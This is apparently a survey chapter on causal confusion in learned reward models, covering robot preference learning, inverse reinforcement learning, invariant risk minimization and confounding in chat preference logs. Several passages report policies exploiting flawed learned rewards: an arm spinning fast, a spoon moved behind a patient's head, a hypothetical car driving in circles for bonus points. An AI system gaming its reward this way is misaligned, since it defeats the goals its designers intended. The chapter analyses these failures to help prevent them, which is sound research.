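Dropout, which randomly hides suspect inputs during training, did not transfer well either. It helped on MountainCar and Hopper, where de Haan and colleagues supplied the previous action as separate inputs. When Wen and colleagues applied it to a history of joint positions, which reveals the previous action only indirectly, it lowered the reward for five of the six robots.

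DAgger is a partial exception, since it helped in both sets of experiments. Guo and colleagues describe it as general but expensive. It needs an expert who can say what to do in the situations the learner reaches, whereas a behavior log records only what people did in the situations they reached themselves.

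## Robot reward models trained on comparisons

A reward model can rely on the wrong cue without anyone noticing until a policy is trained on its scores. In 2022, Tien and colleagues did the first systematic study of causal confusion in learned rewards. They trained reward models for simulated robots, confirmed that the models predicted held-out comparisons well, and then trained policies on the models' scores.

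### Accurate models, failed policies

The study had three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, a robot arm scratches a particular spot on a person's arm.

Each task comes with a formula for the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained an expert policy on this formula, then replaced some or all of its actions with random ones to produce 324 clips of varying quality. They used the formula to label the better clip in every possible pair, which gave 52,326 comparisons per task. They then trained a small neural network on these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss to learn a reward, and trained a policy on the learned reward for a million steps.

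The table compares this policy with one trained on the true reward. The last two columns give each policy's score under the learned reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Score of learned-reward policy | Score of true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2 | 124.0 |
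| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6 | 10.3 |

In all three tasks, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher. Training had therefore raised the policies' scores as intended, and the problem was the reward.

A fourth task, the running robot HalfCheetah, shows why this check is needed. With 52,326 comparisons, the policy trained on the learned reward succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 86% for the policy trained on the true reward. But the policy trained on the true reward also scored higher under the learned reward, so Tien and colleagues attribute the low success rate to policy training. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the reward model received as an input.

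More comparisons helped in the three main tasks, but not enough. Increasing their number from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. The larger dataset had 67 times as many comparisons but was less varied than that implies, because each clip appeared in hundreds of pairs and there were only about eight times as many clips.

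### The spoon behind the head

The Feeding model should have rewarded a short distance between the spoon and the mouth, but it learned to reward the signed difference in their positions. Let y be the spoon's position along a line through the patient's head, with the mouth at 0 and negative values in front of the face. The correct score is −|y|, but the learned score behaved like y.

The correct score and the learned score are identical in front of the face, where both give −30 to a spoon 30 cm away and 0 to a spoon at the mouth. A spoon 30 cm past the mouth gets −30 from the correct score but +30 from the learned one. In nearly all the training clips, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so few comparisons could reveal the difference, and the policy moved the spoon toward the back of the patient's head.

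This is a failure of overlap. The spoon's position does determine the true reward, but the model learned the wrong rule for using it, so removing irrelevant inputs can't correct the error.

### Why optimization exposes the error

Held-out clips resemble the training clips, but policy training favors whatever behavior scores highest, including behavior that no clip contains. A reward model error that is small on typical clips can then become the policy's main source of reward.

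In Reacher, the training clips had a slight correlation between high reward and fast rotation, and the model gave rotation speed a small positive weight. Suppose the learned score is

−distance + 0.01 × speed,

and that distances in the clips vary by up to 0.2 and speeds by up to 5. Speed then changes the score by at most 0.05, so it can reverse the ranking only when two clips have similar distances. But a policy that spins at a speed of 100 gains 1.0, five times what it loses by staying 0.2 away from the target. The actual Reacher policy folded its arm and spun very fast. The reward model had correctly ranked a folded arm below a successful reach in the test data, but those clips didn't combine folding with such fast spinning.

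Tien and colleagues measured this effect with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that depends on the states used for the comparison. In Feeding, they compared a model trained on partly wrong labels with one trained on correct labels. The model with wrong labels was closer to the true reward on the training states (0.136, compared with 0.165) but farther from it on states from policy training (0.164, compared with 0.130). A developer who measured EPIC only on the training states would therefore have chosen the model with wrong labels.

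A policy trained on a wrong reward can still behave well. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model on a grid game that gives 1 point when the agent covers a goal block. Covering the block also hides it, and the model learned to give a reward whenever no goal block was visible. They confirmed this by erasing the block from the image, after which the model's output was close to 1. Yet policies trained on this reward performed almost as well as those trained on the true one, because the agent could make the block disappear only by covering it.

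Michaud and colleagues looked for such errors using saliency maps, which show how strongly the score responds to small changes in each input. Tien and colleagues used the same technique to trace the Reacher policy's spinning to the weight on rotation speed. Even with these maps, developers still have to train a policy to see whether an error matters.

### What makes the error more likely

The Reacher model's inputs included distractor features: joint angles and rotation speeds, which do not directly enter the true reward. Policy performance improved almost steadily as Tien and colleagues removed these inputs. In Feeding, removing distractor features did not help because the main error involved the spoon's position.

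**Label noise.** In one test, a simulated judge chose clips with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the better one, which made just under 3% of the labels wrong. Test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect labels, but the policies were far worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy that were trained on less data. Adding comparisons with the same share of errors appeared to make the policies worse.

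When the Feeding reward model could not observe the food, a causal feature, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food, so this information was needed to learn the reward but not to perform the task. The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main test, probably because this model was larger.

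Larger reward networks steadily improved the Feeding policy when trained on all 52,326 comparisons. In Reacher, performance rose with network size at first, then fell below that of the smallest network. In one case, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on training states (EPIC distance 0.210, compared with 0.233) but farther from it on states from policy training (0.707, compared with 0.598).

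Itch Scratching remained unsolved even with more data, larger networks, perfect labels and no distractors. A scratch counts only if the tool touches a new point near the itch without pressing too hard, so the reward depends on several inputs at once. When Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether a scratch had occurred, performance rose sharply.

Tien and colleagues also tried two general fixes, and neither worked. The first penalized the policy for leaving the training distribution, which made performance worse because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too. For the second, they took ten new clips from the current policy in each of 50 rounds, labeled them with the true reward and continued training. The resulting reward models still had low test error but produced poor policies. This is surprising, since imitation learners improved when experts labeled the situations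 the learners reached, but they describe the experiment as preliminary.

A formula supplied every label, so the study provides little evidence about errors in human judgment. In a small labeling study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most people preferred the clip with the lower true reward in some comparisons, because high-scoring movements can look clumsy or indirect. The clips also came from one expert policy with varying amounts of noise, so unlike in an everyday log, no driver or user had chosen the situations.

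### Choosing which clips to compare

If a few unusual clips can distinguish the right reward from the wrong one, it makes sense to ask people about those clips first. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, tested this idea on fixed sets of recorded clips. They use "reward confusion" to mean causal confusion in a learned reward.

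They built six small grid games with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves. Good agents go straight to the goal and stop, so calm water predicts success, but the water also calms if the agent stops anywhere else. In the other three, a cue such as the goal's position or the key's color is the same in about 90% of training games and varies freely in the tests.

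Their method, IMPEC, maintains a range of plausible reward models instead of a single one. At each step it looks for the clip whose rank would tell the most about which model is right. In symbols, it picks the clip ξ that maximizes

I = H(θ | T, ξ) − H(θ | ψ, T, ξ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, T for the clips ranked so far, ψ for the new clip's rank and H for uncertainty. If one plausible model rewards calm water and another rewards reaching the goal, they disagree about a clip in which the agent stops in the wrong place. Such a clip is therefore a good one to ask about.

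A person then compares the chosen clip with clips already in the ranking until its place is clear. Placing a clip among 30 others takes about five comparisons if each one halves the remaining range, and this orders the new clip relative to all 30. IMPEC adds all these orderings to the training data. It also uses the current reward model to guess the clip's rank, which can reduce the number of comparisons further.

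Chen and colleagues gave IMPEC and ordinary preference learning the same number of comparisons, 300 in four games and 600 in the two harder ones. For IMPEC, they used half or a third of the comparisons for ranking and the rest for random pairs. The table shows the average true reward of the resulting policies over five runs.

| Game | Random pairs | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 18.1 | 0.10 |
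| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 11.8 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 17.7 | 0.08 |
| Lava, goal moved in tests | 3.5 | 7.2 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 11.5 | 0.26 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.37 |

The evidence is suggestive but weak, since only one difference is significant at the 5% level. In a larger test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed twice and ordinary preference learning failed six times. Without the ranking step, IMPEC also failed six times, so choosing informative pairs was not enough by itself to reduce failures.

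Ordinary preference learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC. That is five times the 300 comparisons IMPEC used. Chen and colleagues call it ten times the data because they count only IMPEC's 150 random pairs.

IMPEC assumes that people rank clips consistently and rarely make mistakes. A wrong answer early in the search can put a clip in the wrong half of the ranking and create many wrong labels. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is sensitive to noise, and they used simulated judges with little noise. Driving would be a harder case because people would have to rank motorway and town clips on one scale, and the road can affect their judgment.

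The IMPEC paper includes no test on everyday logs, though the method could work with one because it needs no new recordings. In the motorway-and-town log, IMPEC could search for the 5% of clips that show aggressive driving in town. If the log had neither these clips nor calm motorway clips, IMPEC would have nothing useful to select.

### Changing the scene

A simulator can create the missing combinations. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) chooses the environment as well as the clips, so it intervenes on the context. Suppose a delivery robot's shortest route is always asphalt. A person who prefers that route may like short routes or may like asphalt. Changing the surface on the map separates the two explanations.

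For each candidate environment, CRED samples several plausible rewards and computes the best route under each. It then picks the environment and the pair of routes whose comparison should reduce uncertainty most. In simulation, leaving out the choice of environment lowered final accuracy or slowed learning in all three tasks.

In one study, 25 people each answered six comparisons per task. The median correlation between the learned and true rewards was 0.97 for moving a cup across a table and 0.78 for delivery routes. With random clips in random environments, the medians were 0.75 and 0.57, respectively. The difference in the cup task was not statistically significant.

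The participants were told what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, so the study tested whether the method could recover a known preference. CRED also assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it could not have corrected the Feeding error if the feature list had contained only the signed distance.

### Attaching a reason to each preference

A comparison shows which clip a person prefers but not why. Hwang and colleagues trained a simulated robot on cubes whose color always matched their size. In their method, ReCouPLe, they also ask for a short written reason, such as "the cube is larger".

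A fixed language model turns the task description into a list of numbers, θ, and the reason into another list, ψ. A trainable network turns each clip τ into a list φ(τ) of the same length. The clip's score is the product φ(τ)·θ. ReCouPLe splits this score into a part that lies along the direction of the reason and a remainder:

r_reason = (φ(τ)·ψ)(ψ·θ) / ‖ψ‖²

r_rest = φ(τ)·θ − r_reason.

The Bradley–Terry loss then applies to r_reason alone, so the stated reason has to account for the preference. A second loss, (r_rest(A) − r_rest(B))², pushes the two clips' r_rest values toward equality. A third loss keeps r_reason from making up the whole score. A looser variant allows the r_rest values to differ as long as r_reason accounts for more of the preference than r_rest does.

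The reason alone does not guarantee that the model learns size. The network that represents the clips starts out untrained, and if larger cubes were always red, it could place redness along the direction labeled "larger". The picking and placing tasks help because they have the same reason but opposite color rules. If ψ·θ has the same sign for both task descriptions, which is likely because both mention the larger cube, then φ(τ)·ψ must be higher for the larger cube in both tasks. The network can't meet this condition using redness unless it also recognizes the task and reverses the color rule.

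Hwang and colleagues tested the models with the colors swapped, after training on 1,000 comparisons per task.

| Training method | Accuracy, picking | Accuracy, placing |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54.0% | 83.0% |
| Two tasks, no reasons | 60.0% | 82.0% |
| Two tasks, reasons as an extra training signal | 62.0% | 80.0% |
| ReCouPLe | 82.0% | 94.0% |
| ReCouPLe, looser variant | 63.3% | 80.7% |

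With the original colors, every method scored at least 94%. The third row is adapted from *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), which asks people to compare clips on individual features. This adapted method uses the same reasons as ReCouPLe but leaves the rest of the score free to explain the preference, and it gained almost nothing. Removing the second loss from ReCouPLe had a similar effect, lowering average accuracy on swapped colors from 87.2% to 72.6%. So the benefit comes mainly from limiting how much the rest of the score can explain the preference.

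With 2,000 comparisons per task, ReCouPLe reached 91.3% for picking. It still reached 78.3% when only a quarter of the comparisons had written reasons, which take time to collect. Its advantage over training without reasons was smaller with four tasks. There it scored 77.3% for picking, compared with 70.7% without reasons, and it did worse than training without reasons in one of the other tasks.

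Another test used camera images with a misleading floor color. In one pushing task, good clips had a blue floor and bad ones a gray floor. In a second task, the colors were reversed. When the floor colors were swapped, ordinary single-task models scored 23.3% and 11.3%, far below chance, so they were clearly relying on floor color. The looser variant of ReCouPLe scored 79.3% and 90.0%. It did better than the strict variant here, probably because no single reason could describe all the ways the clips differed.

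In all these color tests, the training tasks had opposite color rules, so the results don't show that reasons can replace overlap when a cue is misleading in the same direction in every task. An everyday log where nearly all aggressive driving happens on motorways may have no second task that reverses the pattern.

ReCouPLe also assumes that people know why they prefer a clip and report it accurately. Programs wrote the preferences and the reasons in these experiments, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy. A study for *PREDILECT* (2024) collected written reasons from people who compared clips of a robot moving among pedestrians, and told them to leave the box blank if they were unsure. For driving, a reason such as "it was tailgating" would lead the model to focus on behavior, but "it was going fast" could lead it to focus on the road again.

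Like IMPEC, ReCouPLe has not been tested on everyday logs. But it would not require new driving, because people could add reasons to recorded clips afterward.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a system that tells people which feature to consider when they compare robot behaviors. The system identifies features it learned poorly from earlier demonstrations, such as the distance between a coffee cup and a person, and selects comparisons whose options differ in those features. In a study with 12 people, both selecting comparisons this way and telling people which feature to consider significantly improved the learned reward, but the researchers supplied the correct list of poorly learned features. In simulation, answers based only on those features eventually held back learning because they didn't show how to weigh those features against the others.

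### Reward models for many robots

Recent robot reward models train on far larger and more varied collections. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses more than a million clips from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The system creates comparisons automatically by pairing successful attempts with failed ones at the same task, pairing clips of two different tasks under the instruction for one of them, and playing parts of successful clips backward to imitate lost progress. Every clip has eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality, a shortcut that also affects language reward models.

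These comparisons differ in how well they control for context. When two clips show different tasks, the model may be able to choose the right one by recognizing objects in the scene, without judging the movement. A success and a failure at the same task are more closely matched. On clips from unfamiliar scenes, adding failed attempts raised agreement between the learned and correct rankings from 0.54 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect.

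Liang and colleagues also trained policies on the learned reward, the test that Tien and colleagues' models failed. On a real robot arm, success at a simple task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of training. With an earlier reward model, RoboReward, it rose to only 55%. RoboReward often gave the highest score when the robot had picked up the wrong object, and the policy learned to keep doing so.

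## Demonstrations pooled from several environments

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behavior would be optimal or nearly optimal. It doesn't require anyone to compare clips, so it seems to suit driving logs, which contain plenty of behavior but no judgments. Developers could also use the learned reward to train a new policy for a different car or road network, whereas a cloned policy only reproduces what drivers did in the original setting.

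### Many rewards for one behavior

Many rewards explain the same demonstrations. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) points out that even a reward of zero everywhere explains them, because it makes every policy equally good. Researchers often exclude this case by assuming that experts choose better actions more often but still vary their choices. A zero reward would then predict random behavior.

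This assumption still leaves a whole family of rewards. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′),

where the sum runs over all possible next situations s′. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in situation s, and β is the strength of the expert's tendency to vary. T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′, and γ is the weight of the next step relative to the present one. The function v can assign any number to each situation. Every choice of v gives a reward that produces exactly the observed behavior, so a log with 1,000 situations leaves 1,000 numbers undetermined, however many demonstrations it contains.

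For example, suppose a reward matches the original except that it adds 5 points for taking the slip road onto a motorway and subtracts 5 for taking the exit. On trips that start and end in town, the two amounts cancel (ignoring discounting), so this reward explains the driving as well as the original. But if roadworks later divert the slip road back into town, a policy trained on this reward can earn 5 extra points per lap by driving in circles.

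### What pooling adds

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from many people and places. Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) argue in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* that pooling them creates spurious correlations. The experts may have faced different dynamics (the way actions change the situation), started from different places, or had personal preferences in addition to a shared goal. Pooling labels all their recorded steps "expert", so if one group liked a particular route and supplied most of the data, being on that route looks like part of the goal.

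Ovinnikov and colleagues demonstrated this on a grid where the goal was to travel from the bottom left corner to the top right. Three groups of simulated experts took different paths and supplied unequal numbers of demonstrations (40, 10 and 1 in the text, but 400, 25 and 3 in a caption). Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning overfitted to the recorded paths and partly failed to recover a useful reward. In another grid, five groups supplied 50 demonstrations each and the reward still followed the paths, so unequal numbers are not the only cause.

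Motorway commuters may supply most of the hours in a driving log pooled from motorways and towns. A reward learned from that log could then favor motorways, even if all the drivers only want to reach their destinations quickly and safely.

### Keeping the environments apart

Differences between environments become useful if the data record which environment each example came from. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues explain this with pictures of cows. In one country, 80% of the cows might stand on green pasture, and in another, 90%. The link between cows and grass is strong but suspect because it varies, while the shape of a cow is the same in both countries. The common practice of shuffling the pictures together destroys the information about how the link varies between countries.

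Suppose driving logs come from two cities, with equal numbers of aggressive and calm clips. A tailgating detector predicts the labels less accurately than road type does, but it is equally accurate in both cities.

| Share of clips where the cue matches the label | City A | City B | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway means aggressive, town means calm | 90% | 80% | 85% |
| Tailgating means aggressive | 75% | 75% | 75% |

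A model that can use only one cue would rely on road type if trained on the pooled data. In a third city where 90% of aggressive clips came from town and 90% of calm ones from motorways, it would be right 10% of the time. A model that relied on tailgating would still be right 75% of the time. These proportions match those of Colored MNIST, a test that Arjovsky and colleagues built from handwritten digits with misleading colors.

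Invariant risk minimization (IRM) turns this comparison into a training objective:

minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over w̄, for every training environment e.

Φ is the representation that turns an input into features, and w is a classifier that turns those features into a prediction. The symbol ∘ means that Φ acts first and w second. Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, and w̄ is any classifier that could replace w. The constraint requires the same classifier to be the best possible in every environment. If Φ keeps only the road, the best score for a motorway is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in city A but log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4 in city B, so no classifier meets the constraint. If Φ keeps only tailgating, the best score is 1.1 in both cities.

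Solving this problem exactly is hard, so Arjovsky and colleagues also propose a practical version, IRMv1:

minimize Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖²] over Φ, with the gradient taken at w = 1.

Φ now produces the score directly, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient ∇_w measures how fast the loss would change if all scores were scaled up slightly. It is zero when no small rescaling would improve the predictions in that environment. The number λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

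In the two-city example, the road model that best fits the pooled data is 85% confident in every prediction. That is too cautious for city A and too confident for city B, which gives a penalty of about 0.0075 in each city. The road model's loss is 0.42, compared with 0.56 for the tailgating model, which has no penalty. The tailgating model therefore has the lower penalized loss only if λ is above about 19. If the road matched the label in 86% and 84% of clips, λ would have to exceed about 460. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) gives a similar theorem, showing that when the training environments are very similar, the penalty can stay small for a model that relies on spurious features.

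### Adding the penalty to reward learning

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, added the IRMv1 penalty to two existing methods, GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL). In both, a network called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's, and the policy earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. AIRL gives the discriminator a special structure so that developers can extract a reusable reward from it. With the penalty, the discriminator minimizes

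L + λ ‖∇_w L‖²,

where L is its classification loss on data from one source and w = 1 again multiplies its output.

They first tested this on a two-dimensional navigation task in which each expert passed through a different intermediate point. They report a consistent benefit, but their results don't support that. They tried four penalty weights with four training schedules for each of two methods, and the penalty improved the true reward in only 16 of the 32 cases. Picking the best weight for each method and schedule gives seven wins out of eight, but a penalty with no effect would win about six by chance, because the best of four results is compared with a single result without the penalty.

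The evidence from simulated robots is stronger. With a single penalty weight, the penalized versions beat the plain ones in all 16 combinations of four robots, two imitation methods and two policy-training algorithms. They also beat a standard smoothness penalty in 15 of the 16. However, many scores varied widely between runs, and the tests used the same dynamics as the demonstrations.

Ovinnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether learned rewards transfer to a changed simulator. They learned rewards for five robots from ten demonstrations each, then changed body mass, joint range, motor range or friction in the simulator and trained new policies on those rewards. One baseline used no penalty, and the other used a penalty that keeps the reward smooth. The table shows the average true reward for AIRL after a change in body mass.

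| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

Across all four changes and three learning methods, the invariance penalty had the highest average in 55 of 60 comparisons. But with AIRL, the smoothness penalty produced most of the same improvement for Walker2D, Hopper and HalfCheetah without using any information about environments. Much of the benefit in those cases may therefore come from restraining an overfitted discriminator. The other two methods did not show this pattern consistently, and with one of them the smoothness penalty lowered HalfCheetah's score under all four changes.

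Ovinnikov and colleagues also selected the penalty weight separately for each robot. They chose from four nonzero values for invariance but only two for smoothness, which favors the invariance penalty. They name the dependence on tuning as the main limitation. The invariance penalty had no significant effect on the policies trained alongside the discriminator, the setting where the 2023 paper had reported large gains.

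The robot demonstrations all came from pretrained policies, with random noise added to some actions for diversity. None of the contexts was designed to be misleading, so the results show that the rewards still work when a robot's body or surroundings change, but not that the penalty can remove a cue such as road type.

### When the preference depends on the road

IRM needs each example labeled with its environment. Ovinnikov and Buhmann write that IRMv1 works without the environments being explicitly specified, but the two-city example contradicts this. Merging the two logs makes the road model's 85% confidence exactly right for the data, so its penalty falls to zero.

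The misleading correlation must also vary between environments. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of traffic that is heavy in daylight and sparse at night. If logs from ten cities all showed this pattern, IRM would treat brightness as a reliable sign of traffic. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, deliberately builds training environments with different strengths of spurious correlation. Developers working with everyday logs have to find such differences in the data.

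Finally, the preference must be the same in every environment. Suppose passengers approve of hard acceleration 80% of the time when the car joins a motorway, but only 20% in town. If developers treat the two kinds of road as separate environments, the relation between acceleration and approval reverses between them. A model whose only input is acceleration would have to give it no weight, although passengers care about it.

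Giving the model the road type does not solve this. IRM compares environments only at feature values that occur in both, and a feature that reveals the road never has the same value in both. The constraint then only requires the rule to fit each road's data as well as possible, which is already the goal of ordinary training. If passengers approve more often on motorways, for example, the rule still scores motorways higher.

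It is better to treat cities as the environments, provided each city has both kinds of road. The preference for hard acceleration on slip roads and gentle acceleration in town can then stay the same across cities while the share of aggressive drivers on motorways varies. But if passengers in one city really prefer a livelier ride, IRM may discard that preference too.

### Criticisms and replies

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, calculated how many environments IRM needs. In their linear model, some features have a fixed relation to the label, while others have a relation that varies between environments. IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. Otherwise it relies on the varying features, even with unlimited data from each environment. If ten varying features distinguish the roads in a log,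 developers would need at least 11 environments.

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly satisfy the penalized objective and look almost perfect on the training environments, yet behave like a model trained without the penalty in environments that differ enough from them. If the misleading correlations reverse, its accuracy falls almost to zero.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can fail where the exact one succeeds. In their simplified Colored MNIST, the digit matched the label 90% of the time in both training environments, while the color matched it 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. In a test environment where the color matched only 10% of the time, the loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ordinary training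 and 0.38 for the version of IRM that underlies IRMv1. This version fails because it checks only whether rescaling the scores would help, and some predictors that use color pass that check. Adding more environments, even infinitely many, did not fix the problem.

The main empirical criticism comes from *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), which compared nine algorithms on seven collections of images from different sources. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best earlier results. *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) lists an average accuracy across six of these collections of 70.9% for ordinary training and 70.6% for IRM. Even on Colored MNIST, IRM reached only 52.0%, compared with 51.5% for ordinary training.

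*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) argues that most image benchmarks pooled from several sources are a poor test of invariant risk minimization (IRM). People label pictures by looking at them, so the relation between picture and label hardly changes between sources, and IRM can improve little on ordinary training. According to the paper, IRM should help when confounders make that relation vary and the environments overlap. Driving logs do have confounders, so image benchmark results alone are not a good reason to dismiss IRM for reward learning. However, the logs that most need help do not meet the overlap requirement.

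Part of the problem may be the optimization method. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results for IRMv1 with two optimizers on a version of Colored MNIST. One gave a test loss of 0.69, the same as answering "50%" every time. A reward model that always gives the same answer would avoid the misleading cue but provide no signal for training a policy. The other optimizer gave a loss of 0.47, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training and 0.24 for an ideal reference model. The paper's own alternative to IRM reached 0.29.

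Better optimization may not always be enough. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems in which the data determine the invariant features, but no fast algorithm can find them, assuming a related problem is hard. They also show that, for one kind of shift between environments, the amount of data needed grows with the inverse square of a measure of environment diversity, so halving the diversity quadruples the data needed.

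### Identifying the reward from several environments

Demonstrations from separate environments can also resolve the original ambiguity between rewards. The reward with extra points for taking the slip road explains the driving while the motorway is open, but it predicts that drivers will circle when the slip road leads back into town. Recordings of drivers who face the diversion and don't circle would rule it out.

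Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner free to choose any dynamics needs only a few experiments to recover the reward as fully as possible. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test of whether data from two given environments determine the reward up to an added constant. The possible rewards for each environment depend on a separate unknown function v, and both environments must have the same reward. With S situations, this gives a system of linear equations in 2S unknowns, and the reward is determined exactly when 2S − 1 of the equations are independent. In a grid with 100 cells, two experts were enough to determine the reward when random moves interfered with their actions at rates of 20% and 40%.

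The test always fails if some part of the situation, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A bonus for sunshine can't affect any decision, so no number of experts can reveal whether it is part of the reward. This ambiguity matters little for training a policy. In a grid with changing wind, Rolland and colleagues recovered a reward from four experts who had faced different wind patterns. The reward remained ambiguous, but it produced an optimal policy under a new pattern. But if developers used such a reward to compare recorded drivers, a sunshine bonus would raise the scores of those who drove on sunny days.

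Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove the ambiguity. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, random changes in productivity made it impossible to identify a reward of unrestricted form. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known quantities, such as sales and capital, two environments were enough to determine the weights exactly. Applying this approach to driving would require a complete list of what people care about.

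*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) addresses the cost of collecting demonstrations. Its method first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the environment that should reveal the most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The paper proves that, after the first phase, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on how many environments are available.

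In a test with 100 random mazes, a variant without the first phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The variant often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert who wanders at random in such a maze shows that no reachable place is better than another. Choosing among environments made no difference when they all revealed the same information.

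The proofs assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and is the same in every environment, and the experiments used small simulated worlds. Villin and colleagues also find an error in new environments that no number of demonstrations can reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. Developers can't choose the environments in an existing driving log, but a similar calculation could help them decide where to record next.

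## Chat logs in which users choose their own prompts

Researchers can separate a shared goal from local habits in demonstrations pooled from several places if the data record where each example came from. Chat logs are harder to handle because the users who judge the answers also set the context by writing the prompts. A user's aims affect both the prompt and the judgment of the answer, a confounder that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar were the first to study explicitly.

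If a reward model gives a bonus to a type of prompt, the bonus cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. But a user's aims can change which answer the user picks, and that effect doesn't cancel.

### The user's aim as a confounder

In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's main example, some chatbot users are medical experts. Experts ask more questions about niche topics, which lead to complex answers full of jargon. Experts are also more likely to prefer such answers.

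Suppose half the users are experts, but they write 90% of the specialist prompts. Given a technical answer and a plain one, experts choose the technical answer 80% of the time and other users choose it 10% of the time. In the log, the technical answer wins 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 10% = 73% of the comparisons on specialist prompts. If randomly chosen users judged the same answers, it would win only 45%.

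The 73% figure is a correct average for the people who currently ask these questions. It becomes misleading when the mix of users changes, or when a newly diagnosed patient asks one of these questions.

### What a log must satisfy

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state three conditions under which we can infer from a log what people would prefer. Let X be the prompt, Y and Y′ the two answers, and L the recorded choice, with L = 1 if the user prefers Y. L(x; y, y′) is the choice the user would make if shown the particular texts x, y and y′.

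- **Consistency:** L = L(X; Y, Y′). The recorded choice is the one the user would make for the texts actually shown.
- **No unobserved confounding:** L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′). What a user would choose, for any given texts, is independent of which texts that user sees.
- **Overlap:** 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1. Every combination of texts has some chance of occurring.

Together, these conditions imply that

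E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is what the average choice would be if everyone judged these texts, and the right side is the average choice in the log. In the medical example, the two sides differ because the second condition fails. The left side is 45% and the right side is 73%.

If the log also records the user's aim C, the last two conditions need to hold only among users with the same aim. The log then gives the correct 80% for experts and 10% for everyone else, as long as both groups ask specialist questions.

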